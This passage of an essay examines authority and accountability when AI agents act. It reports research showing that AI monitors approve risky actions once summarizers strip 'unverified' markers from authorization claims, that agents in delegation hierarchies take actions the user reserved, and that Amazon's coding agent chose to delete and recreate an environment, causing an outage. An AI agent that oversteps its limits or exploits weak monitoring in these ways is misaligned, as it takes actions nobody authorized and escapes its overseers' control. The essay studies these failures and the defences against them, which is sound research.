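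To measure the effect, Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be proper with real authorization, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data. Eleven monitors judged each action under four conditions: no claim of authorization, a claim marked as unverified, the same claim unmarked, and the same claim marked as verified. The table shows approval rates for five of the monitors.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Unmarked | Marked verified |
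|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

For four of these monitors, losing the warning made approval much more likely. Qwen2.5-14B approved three quarters of the actions even when nobody had claimed any authorization, so it was mainly the warning that had kept it from approving them. For Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the unmarked claim made a large difference compared with no claim. Mistral-7B approved almost everything, so it hardly worked as a check.

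It is also debatable whether a monitor is wrong to trust an unmarked claim. The monitors had no way to check any of the claims, including those marked as verified. A person told by their own company's system that an action was authorized might well believe it. If that trust is reasonable, the fault lies mainly with whatever removed the warning.

Ordinary components often removed the warning. Hu had two AI models judge whether 60 summaries and 250 stored notes preserved its meaning. Summarizers lost it in 10% to 13% of cases, and the five models that compressed notes for memory lost it in 36% to 90%.

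Hu then joined a summarizer, a memory component and a monitor into one system. Three monitors approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions when the warning was intact, but 57% to 81% after the notes had passed through the other components. With the warning intact, the monitors also refused about half or more of the safe requests, so the warning made them more cautious in general but no better at telling safe actions from risky ones.

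A better summarizer preserved the wording of the warning 98% of the time, compared with 59% for the original, but the two monitors in this test still approved 43% and 48% of risky actions. Hu also told monitors not to rely on unverified authorization. This eliminated the effect in two models, increased it in another, and led a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status as separate data attached to the claim, which fits Zhan and colleagues' results with labels.

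Most of Hu's monitors were small open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and neither of the two hosted models was a leading one. A stronger monitor might detect that something is missing and request it, but it would still need some way to consult the original, because it could not recover the warning from the text it was given.

In some systems, one agent gives instructions to others, which may pass them on. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user asked for some work but reserved certain actions for later approval. In one, agents had to check and prepare vendor payments but not issue any until the user agreed. Xu and colleagues hold that delegation may copy or narrow the user's authority but not create or widen it. Under this principle, preparing a payment does not give an agent permission to send it.

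A single agent took reserved actions in at most 1% of tasks. With one level of supervisors above the agents that did the work, the rate was 2.7%, and with three levels it was 19.8%. The deeper systems also had more agents and handoffs, so the experiment doesn't show that depth alone caused the increase. Agents that worked as equals took reserved actions in under 1% of tasks, but they completed about 86% of their tasks, compared with 97% for the hierarchies.

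Xu and colleagues compared two protections. The first checked every pending action against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorized actions for every set of models and lowered the completion rate by only 1.6 points overall. The second passed a progressively narrower statement of authority from agent to agent and blocked so much required work that the completion rate fell by up to 36.3 points. Checking the original request worked better than relying on successive copies, just as rebuilding a memory from the full history did.

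Even a real approval can end up covering something its giver never approved. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) includes cases where a coding harness lets an approval outlast its session or pass to another agent. A prototype that tied approvals to a particular agent and session stopped both failures in tests on one harness, with 19 or 20 runs for each type of failure.

### Whether an approval that nobody gave counts

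Suppose the agent orders the $6,000 of reception refreshments, TableWorks delivers them, and the company then discovers that nobody authorized the purchase. The company could say that there was no authorization, that the authorization was real because everyone accepted it, or that the authorization binds the company only toward those who reasonably relied on it.

The case for calling it void begins with the fact that the approver had the institutional power to extend the buyer's authority to refreshments, and the writer model did not. If a false record were enough to create authority, the model would in effect have a power that the company had withheld from it. The worse its software became, the less control the company would have over its spending. The majority in *Pintarich* took a similarly strict view of the tax office's letter, because no official had reached the conclusion it expressed.

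This view doesn't require somebody to think about each approval separately. In *Pintarich*, the Federal Court of Australia discussed an earlier case about two organizations that wanted to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The local council refused one by giving the other a permit, even without considering the refusal separately. That refusal followed from the council's decision, but permission to buy refreshments doesn't follow from anything the approver decided, and the amendment suggests that the approver didn't give it.

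The drawback is that other people can't see how a record was made. Justice Kerr warned in his *Pintarich* dissent that disregarding the letter might put the tax office's interests above those of the bank that had relied on the letter. TableWorks is in much the same position as that bank.

Someone who thinks institutional facts depend on acceptance might reply that the authorization was real, because everyone who dealt with the order treated it as authorized. On an acceptance theory, there may seem to be nothing more to authorization than that. A practical advantage of this view is that people could trust what the system shows them.

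But it misdescribes what the people at the company accept, which is that the approver's grants count. They treated this order as authorized because they believed the approver had granted it. If they would withdraw their acceptance on learning the truth, they were mistaken about whether the order met their rule, and their acceptance did not create a new rule. Otherwise nobody could ever discover that an approval was missing, because believing in it would be enough to create it.

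Later acceptance can still change the outcome. If the approver learns what happened and decides to let the order stand, the company has ratified it. If the company learns that its memory lists refreshments as permitted and lets such orders continue for months, the practice may well have become its rule. A company could also decide in advance to treat every entry in its permission database as valid, including errors. That choice to bear the risk would give even a false entry real authority.

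The way courts treat officials whose appointments turn out to be defective supports the view based on reliance. Under the de facto officer doctrine, which the US Supreme Court discussed in *Ryder v. United States* (1995), an act done under the appearance of official title can be valid even if the official is later found to have been improperly appointed. In *United States v. Royer* (1925), the Court presumed that the requirements for an official act had been met unless there was contrary evidence. People could hardly deal with a government if they had to investigate every appointment first.

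In *Ryder*, the court refused to apply the doctrine to two judges of a military appeals court, partly because the defendant had challenged their appointment before they ruled on his case. Someone who objects in time has not relied on the appearance of authority. The analogy is imperfect, because even in a defective appointment somebody tried to appoint the official, whereas nobody tried to let the agent buy refreshments.

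Even so, reliance gives the most sensible result for TableWorks. The company set up the agent and let it place orders, and the caterer couldn't see the agent's memory, so the caterer can argue that the agent had apparent authority. That argument would be much weaker if the company had sent TableWorks the amendment that limited purchases to lunches. The approver didn't authorize the refreshments in either case. The company may have to pay for them, but it can still correct the record and refuse the next order.

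Relying on an apparent approval protects the person who relied on it, but that reliance should not be used against the people the approval was meant to protect. Suppose a developer merges a change because an agent's note wrongly says a colleague approved it. The developer may deserve no blame. But if the company promised a customer that a second person would review every change, the developer's good faith does not replace the missing review.

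It seems best to treat an approval that nobody gave as void, while protecting outsiders who reasonably relied on it. By contrast, a reviewer who clicks "Approve" without reading gives a defective but valid approval, because the reviewer had the power to approve and used it.

Both problems can occur in the same transaction. Suppose a company requires a manager's authorization and a monitor's approval before anyone can export customer data. A summarizer changes "the manager has probably agreed" to "authorized", and the monitor approves the export on that basis. The company can withdraw the monitor's approval, but the manager never authorized the export, so it has met only one of the two requirements.

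## When reliance turns a recommendation into a decision

Tracing the records can reveal that nobody gave an approval. When an authorized person did sign, it is harder to tell who made the decision. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, and an employee with the power to grant it clicks "Refuse" a second later. The bank's records name the employee as the decision-maker, but the applicant would probably have got the same answer from any employee in that role.

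### Deciding in form and deciding in effect

A person makes the formal decision if the institution's rules count that person's act as the decision. An output is the effective decision if whoever acts on it would rarely do anything but follow it. At this bank, the software's output is the effective decision, even though the employee makes the formal one.

It is tempting to measure reliance by how often people follow the recommendation, but that figure doesn't distinguish copying from agreement. A better measure compares what people do with the same applications under opposite recommendations:

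effect = P(refusal | software recommends refusal) − P(refusal | software recommends approval)

Suppose that at each of two banks, software recommends refusing 100 applications and staff refuse 95 of them. Each bank then gives the same files to similar staff, but with recommendations to approve. At the first bank, staff still refuse 90 because they find the problems themselves. At the second, they refuse only 5. Recommending refusal rather than approval therefore raises the refusal rate by 5 percentage points at the first bank and 90 at the second, although staff at both banks followed the original advice equally often.

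At 90 points, it is fair to say that the software decides. There is no natural cut-off below that, and a sensible choice depends on why the rules require a person. If the signature only records who released the money, complete reliance may be harmless. If it is supposed to ensure that a person judges each application, even 50 points is a lot, because the recommendation then settles the outcome for about half of them.

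### When a credit score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this kind of reliance in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting, for example, how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

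Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA's scoring would fall outside this article. The CJEU rejected that view in four steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
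2. SCHUFA produces the score automatically.
3. Lenders draw "strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affects the applicant.
4. Where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing it is therefore an automated decision in itself.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third step. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out, the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. It should therefore make no difference if SCHUFA's contracts call the score advisory. Awkwardly, SCHUFA's legal position then depends on its clients' habits, because the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does.

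The court accepted this because otherwise there would be a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If scoring only counted as preparation for a decision, OQ could not demand that information from SCHUFA. She might be able to demand it from the lender, but lenders generally don't have it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another send the refusal.

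Under the ruling, such a score is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract between the person and the company, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. The German court doubted that German law authorized SCHUFA to produce scores, because the relevant provision regulated only their use.

This ruling gave SCHUFA duties but no institutional power. It still can't refuse anyone a loan, and a bank can still lend to someone with a very poor score. An output can count as a "decision" under Article 22, and so bring obligations to explain and justify it, even if its maker has no power over the final outcome.

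### How much human involvement is enough

In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority applied the same reasoning to a case with no human signature. According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. The authority found that nobody had been involved in the rejection and that a score from the credit agency KSV1870 had been decisive. It barred KSV1870 from calculating and sending scores on this customer for automated decisions without the customer's consent.

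Cases are harder when a person signs the decision. A commentary on the SCHUFA ruling, published on the legal site Mondaq, argues that the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a bank employee makes the final decision, as long as the employee really deliberates. That seems right about the bank's own decision. It is less clear that this deliberation also takes the score outside Article 22, since an employee may think carefully about every application and still refuse almost everyone with a low score.

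UK rules now address the person's role more directly. In February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow automated decisions subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). In March, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Under the draft, as the law firm Wiggin summarizes it, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. According to an article for employers on the legal site Chambers, the ICO expects the person's involvement to be active and genuine and to come before the decision takes effect, and it expects the person to have authority to change the outcome.

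The British test and the CJEU's could lead to different results for the careful employee who nearly always follows the score. The British rules on automated decisions would not apply, because the employee's involvement is meaningful. The CJEU's reasoning might still cover the score, because a low one leads to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU's approach is better for an applicant who wants to know how the score works, but the British test gives companies a stronger reason to employ reviewers who properly examine each case.

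### Denials signed in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna rejected some claims. Cigna had a list of tests and procedures that it would pay for if the patient had certain diagnoses, and its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system flagged claims that didn't match the list. Medical directors, the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

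Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor agreed, because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

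ProPublica also describes a 2014 presentation, made when Cigna was considering adding a nerve test to the list. Officials estimated that the change would lead to over 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They could make this forecast before any medical director had seen the claims. The estimate may have allowed for some disagreement by reviewers, but together with the 1.2-second average, it suggests that officials made most of the decisions when they changed the list.

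Cigna disputes much of this account. Its public reply, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, describes PxDx as simple code-matching software used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all the claims it handles. It also says that nobody goes without care because of the review, which takes place after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

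In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and maintains that directors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. Its best argument is that directors could work quickly because the medical judgement was already in the policies, which reflected the medical evidence. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, checking whether a code is on the list may need very little thought.

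This would be a good defence if Cigna had told its members that a coverage policy would decide their claims. But according to a lawsuit patients filed in July 2023, their plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

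California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The court found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of this law, because doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

At this stage, the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so it has not found that Cigna's doctors behaved as described. Three of the six patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their cases. The court also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. The remaining claims therefore concern who made the decisions, and Cigna could lose on them even if its policies justified every denial.

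In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The label shouldn't matter much, because even a printed list could in effect determine the outcome if doctors signed whatever it implied.

The case is currently set for trial on 30 November 2027. In their *Joint Stipulation* of August 2026, the parties proposed that the patients ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of a larger group, and that written arguments on that request continue until March 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

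The European and American courts treated the same kind of reliance in opposite ways. The CJEU counted the software's output as a decision, while the California court refused to count a doctor's signature as the decision the plan had promised if the doctor did no more than sign. An approval given without looking may be valid by default, but the court read this plan as requiring a doctor's determination.

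### What acceptance rates can show

Evidence about how people use AI recommendations often consists of acceptance rates, which are easy to misread. Suppose a coding agent asks its user for permission to run 100 commands, two of which would delete important files, and the user accepts 98. The user may have refused exactly the two dangerous commands, or refused two harmless ones and let the dangerous ones through. The acceptance rate is 98% either way. (The share of changes that Vercel's engineers approved without comment has a similar weakness.)

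An informative study has to establish which recommendations were wrong, for instance by planting some errors. It can then report how often people reject bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones. To measure the effect of the recommendations, it also needs a group that judges the same cases without them.

Cigna's figures don't help with these questions, because software alone approved the 94% of claims that Cigna paid automatically. Judging the doctors would require knowing how many of the remaining 6% a medical director chose to pay, and how many should have been paid. The first number might be recoverable from Cigna's records, and Cigna has given the patients' lawyers nearly 2.1 million pages of them.

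Appeals provide some evidence about mistakes, but only in the denials that people contest. ProPublica found a Cigna document estimating that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that was accurate, appeals could correct at most 5% of denials. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a separate part of its business that covers older and disabled people, patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorize treatment in advance. Reviewers overturned about 80% of those, according to figures that a congressional committee's chair cited and ProPublica reported, so appeals reversed roughly 16% of all the refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% can't be applied to the refusals that nobody contested, or to PxDx.

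The ICO examined the recruitment practices of more than 30 employers and published its findings in March 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that employers often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. In a draft impact assessment two months later, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This is good reason to doubt that a recruiter whose name is on a rejection considered the application. It doesn't establish the effect of the tools' recommendations, which depends on how often recruiters would have reached a different result without them.

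### Relying on a good adviser

Someone could object that relying heavily on a good adviser is reasonable and doesn't transfer authority to the adviser. Patients usually take the treatment their doctor recommends, and company directors usually follow their lawyers' advice, but the patient still consents and the directors still decide. If software is right 98% of the time, a conscientious reviewer should agree with it about 98% of the time. A reviewer who disagreed more often just to show independence would make the results worse.

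The objection is correct if authority means institutional power. A lender that follows every score keeps the power to lend, and Cigna's medical directors kept the power to pay claims. In Ásta's terms, a director who signs still confers the status "denied", even if the director is tracking the software's flag and not the patient's medical need. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't contradict this, since it gave the scoring company only duties.

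A person can reasonably rely on software and still fail to do what the rules require. If a health plan promises that a doctor will decide, a doctor who defers completely to excellent software may break that promise even when the results are accurate. Where the law allows, the insurer could change the plan to say that software will apply the insurer's published policies, so that members and employers know what they are buying.

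Someone who relies sensibly on a recommendation, unlike someone who agrees automatically, also responds to warning signs. A patient who follows medical advice can ask questions, mention an allergy or get a second opinion. A reviewer likewise needs information that could reveal a mistake, time to consider it, and the freedom to disagree without penalty. If a company assigns more cases than anyone could assess, the reviewer has no real chance to notice the exceptions, and it becomes hard to say who is accountable for them.

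This also helps to interpret a very high rate of agreement. A medical director who reads each patient's record and follows the software 97 times out of 100 may well be relying on a good adviser. A director who sees only the codes, however, can't recognize a patient whose record justifies a test that the list excludes. More accurate software would leave fewer such patients, but the director still couldn't identify them.

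## Who answers for the act

Someone may still be accountable for a wrong decision even if nobody had a real chance to notice that it was wrong, because "accountable" covers several things. It can refer to who made the decision, who must explain it, who must cover the loss or who can undo it. If a shopkeeper overcharges a customer at the till, the shopkeeper is the answer to all four questions. When an AI agent is involved, the four questions often have different answers.

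### One approved change, four answers

Suppose an online shop requires one approving review for each change to its code. Months ago, an administrator allowed an AI reviewer to give that approval. A developer now asks a coding agent to make the checkout page faster. The AI reviewer approves the agent's change, the developer merges it, and over the weekend the shop charges 400 customers twice. Some go overdrawn, and their banks add fees.

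| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who did it? | The developer merged the change, but one agent wrote it, another approved it, and the administrator had made such approvals count |
| Who must explain it? | The developer can explain why they wanted the change, and the administrator why the reviewer's approvals count, but neither can say why this change looked safe |
| Who pays? | The shop, which owes its customers their money back |
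| Who can undo it? | Any engineer with write permission can restore the old code, but only the finance team can return the money |

Even undoing the change takes several steps. Withdrawing the approval has no effect once the developer has merged the code. Restoring the old code prevents further double charges but doesn't refund the earlier ones, and a refund doesn't cancel the banks' fees. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of practitioners' concerns, reports fears of this sort of damage, where an agent with write access does something nobody can roll back and there is no clear owner to stop it.

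### When nobody had enough control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known argument that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. It starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. On this principle, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible while it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

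Learning machines create a responsibility gap, meaning cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It also could not have removed all such errors beforehand, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

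This argument applies to a reviewing agent if nobody can predict its verdict on a particular change, whether or not the agent keeps learning.

However, an agent's output counts as an approval only because of a rule, whereas a lift moves regardless of what rules people accept. The administrator couldn't control what the reviewer concluded about the checkout page, but did control whether its approval counted. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) describe a similar general reply to Matthias, that people who knowingly deploy an unpredictable machine are responsible for deploying it. The usual objection, that society would lose too much by refusing such machines, is weak here because the administrator could have kept the reviewer's comments without letting its approvals count.

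### The person nearest the failure

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for what an automated system does can fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control. The person protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes but objects to accounts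 that leave out the designers, managers and regulators.

A dispute over an outage at Amazon shows how hard it is to judge such cases from outside. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud-computing business failed after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which cites the Financial Times, Kiro had determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". TechTarget reports that Amazon blamed "user error" and said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Gizmodo quotes the company calling it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

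Both accounts could be true, since one is about what chose the deletion and the other is about what should have prevented it. Amazon reasonably argues that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. But calling it "user error" directs attention to the engineers and away from whoever set up that access and whoever encouraged them to use Kiro, which Gizmodo says Amazon had pushed hard since July. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the engineers took the blame for other people's decisions.

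Timaite and Castelle warn in *Agents without Agency* that convincing the public that models are "agentic" may help companies and developers shift blame from themselves onto software.

In March 2026, Amazon's online shop held a meeting about a series of outages. According to a CNBC report cited by Fortune (2026), an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. The company responded by making a named person responsible for each AI-assisted change, according to the title of Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Whether that person can answer for the changes depends partly on how many they have to review.

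### Sixty requests and time for twenty

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that individual sign-offs stop working once agents produce changes fast enough. They define a responsibility vacuum for a decision *D* as follows, where *E* is any entity:

Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

A decision occurred in name, but no one had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is a formal right, recognized by the organization, to make the decision. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it could fail, well enough to take responsibility for it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the code, so even an expert can lack it on a busy day.

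A reviewer can understand every decision that needs approval if the daily number is no greater than the number they can properly check. If it exceeds that number by more than some factor, which depends on the workplace, each decision gets too little time, and the reviewer approves changes because of signs such as passing tests. Agents can work in parallel, so the number of decisions can rise very quickly, whereas the number that can be properly checked rises at best in step with the number of reviewers.

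Suppose a careful review takes 15 minutes and a reviewer has five hours a day for reviews. That allows 20 real reviews, so *H* is 20. If 60 requests arrive each day and the company wants them all approved that day, the reviewer could read 20 carefully and approve the other 40 unread, or spend five minutes on each. If nobody can understand a typical change in five minutes, then under the second approach none of the 60 gets a real review. Either way, the company's records show 60 approvals that look alike. A reviewer who insisted on 15 minutes each would leave 40 requests waiting after the first day and 200 by the end of a five-day week. The company could hire two more reviewers, but that would help only until the agents produced more requests.

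The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't quite produce a vacuum, because the definition applies to a single decision and the argument is about the total. The reviewer has authority over each of the 60 requests and has the capacity to spend 15 minutes checking any one of them, but can't check them all. There is a vacuum only if "the time available" means an equal share of the day, and reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. A reviewer who chose to check the 20 riskiest changes could explain that choice.

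The argument also assumes that a person must approve each decision individually, that nobody is responsible for decisions as a batch, and that the organization puts speed before depth. An organization can change all three, as Romanchuk and Bondar accept. A manager who knows the figures and keeps these arrangements can answer for the 40 unread approvals, even though the reviewer can't.

The word "entity" in the definition causes another problem. A good reviewing agent could have authority under the repository's settings, and capacity because it has run the code and traced its effects. Under the definition there would then be no vacuum, although customers still couldn't get their money back from the agent. Romanchuk and Bondar define capacity partly as understanding enough to "warrant responsibility", so they could reply that an agent's understanding is never enough. The definition would then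 rely on a prior view about who can be responsible.

The paper's most surprising claim is that adding automated checks makes matters worse. A reviewer who sees more passed checks but has no more time will rely on them, because they are quicker to read than code. Eventually, reviewers no longer routinely read the code, and *H* falls. That may well happen in some teams, but checks can also do part of the reviewer's work. If new tests cut a careful review from 15 minutes to 10, *H* rises from 20 to 30. If they also reject 30 of the 60 requests before the reviewer sees them, the reviewer has time to read the other 30. A company could find out which effect is stronger by planting faults that the tests don't cover and comparing how many of them reviewers catch with few checks and with many.

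The paper offers no data, and Romanchuk and Bondar maintain that their argument needs none. This is fair for the arithmetic, since agents could always produce more requests than a fixed number of people can check. But they need evidence that understanding collapses at a threshold instead of declining gradually, that extra checks reduce understanding, and that companies have reached this point. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per denial, which the company disputes, is the sort of figure that would help. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that documented incidents over the past year have shown that AI tools may make changes faster than people can check them. But the article opens with two large outages in November 2026 that have no known link to AI.

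### Whether there is a gap at all

The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarizes his argument, there is no gap if we can trace responsibility for a machine's action to a person. If we can't, and machines aren't fit to bear responsibility either, then nobody is a proper target for blame. It is then a mistake to demand someone to blame, so there is still no gap.

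This argument is persuasive about blame, since nobody thinks a culprit is missing when lightning destroys a house. But organizations require approvals partly so that somebody will answer for what happens. If the shop promised its bank that a named engineer would vouch for every change to the payment code, and no engineer can, then the person it promised is missing.

Vallor and Vierkant doubt that lack of knowledge and control is the real problem, because people often don't know why they acted as they did, and we hold them responsible anyway. They think AI systems are different because the people behind them are seldom exposed to those they harm. The shop's 400 customers will probably complain to a support agent and never meet the administrator. Vallor and Vierkant add that when the harm is grave, a corporate fine may not satisfy the victims' sense of justice. A prompt refund and an apology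 would probably satisfy customers who were charged twice.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who, through sheer bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame but still owes the parents an account of what happened, and it would be callous to walk away. Several people can each owe a full answer, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

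By this test, the developer and the administrator both owe the customers an answer, and perhaps the engineers who built the reviewer do too. But Kiener allows that an answer can be as short as "I did my best", and accepts that having so many answerable people is hard to deal with in practice. The customers might receive several sincere apologies without learning why the shop charged them twice. To give them a proper explanation, the shop has to make it somebody's job and give that person access to the records.

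### Paying for a change and owning it

It is usually easier to establish who pays than who was at fault, because a court can make an organization pay without finding an individual at fault, as in Air Canada's chatbot case. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests corporate law as a precedent for harm that many agents cause together, because corporate law treats a firm as a single legal entity. Under strict liability, a firm must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Insurance can then spread the cost, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes insurance for harm caused by autonomous agents.

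A business can pay for a harm without explaining it or preventing the next one. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that liability matters only after a failure unless the prospect of it leads to preventive controls. Strict liability may also make an explanation less likely, because customers who can win without proving what went wrong have less reason to find out, and the shop has less reason to tell them.

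Romanchuk and Bondar say an organization can avoid a responsibility vacuum by limiting the number of changes, making someone responsible for a batch or a whole system, or accepting liability for the results and letting the system decide. Amazon's sign-off by senior engineers keeps responsibility with individuals, so it will work only if there are no more changes than those engineers can read.

For low-risk changes, assigning an owner to the whole batch seems the most promising option. Suppose the owner picks 20 of each day's 60 changes at random and reviews them carefully, which makes 100 of 300 in a five-day week. If 9 of the 300 contain a fault that a careful review would reveal, the owner will find three on average and has a better than 97% chance of finding at least one. The owner can then pause the agent's approvals and investigate.

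About six faults would still get through. The owner answers for letting the arrangement continue, and the error rate is good evidence for judging that decision. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because a good average doesn't rule out a particular error, which would be a strong objection if the owner claimed to understand every change. The owner must also have the power to stop the approvals, or the job would only create another moral crumple zone.

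### Records that outlast their readers

Whoever has to explain a failure will need both records and the ability to interpret them. The Inca recorded information in knotted cords called khipus, which survive even though the practice of reading them has died out. Tallam (2026) argues in *The Khipu Problem* that organizations could lose the ability to read the records of AI systems in the same way. A company might have every log, tool call and approval from an incident and still be unable to piece them together into a single action.

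Such a company has lost what Tallam calls interpretive continuity. A reader, such as an auditor, a court or a customer, must be able to recover which events belonged to the action, who requested it, on what authority and within what limits, what evidence the system used or could have used, which software ran, and what the outcome was. They must be able to do so without relying on insiders' memories.

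Suppose the shop investigates the double charges a year later, after the developer and the administrator have left. It could face any of these difficulties:

| Evidence | Example | What Tallam recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No record shows who turned on the reviewer's approvals | Recover the record, or be less confident |
| Ambiguous | A log shows that the reviewer opened the payment rules, but not whether they affected its verdict | Review the evidence and let people dispute what it means |
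| Structurally unreadable | The agents worked on several changes at once, and nothing links their tool calls to a particular change | Block or restrict such actions, or review them more fully before treating the outcome as settled |

Unreadable evidence may often be a special case of missing evidence. If every log had included the same identifier for the checkout change, investigators could have connected the tool calls. The distinction is still useful because nobody can reliably add that identifier a year later, and keeping more logs of the same kind wouldn't help. However, Tallam's argument is conceptual and includes no data on how often investigators face such records.

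Tallam also recommends recording what a system could have read but didn't, and what it had no access to. This would improve code review, because a later reader could see from a list of the files Copilot skipped how much of the change it had inspected. Tallam would also stop some consequential actions if the system can't keep a readable record of them. That is sensible for large payments and deletions, but excessive for a spelling correction.

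### When there is no reason to give

A readable record may still show that nobody made the decision. For example, the $6,000 order from the caterer TableWorks rested on a permission that existed only in an agent's faulty memory. Nobody approved the order, but the company that ordered the food probably has to pay, and it can't return food that people have eaten.

Hidden status promotion leaves it unclear who must explain the act. Kiener distinguishes explaining what caused an act from answering for it in the full sense, which means giving the reasons that seemed to justify it. An engineer can explain how refreshments got into the memory, and the approver can say that they never agreed to them. But no one can give the company's reasons for buying $6,000 of refreshments, because the company never considered the purchase. Appointing a responsible person in advance solves only part of the problem,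 because that person can be made to answer for the memory system but still can't give a reason for the purchase.

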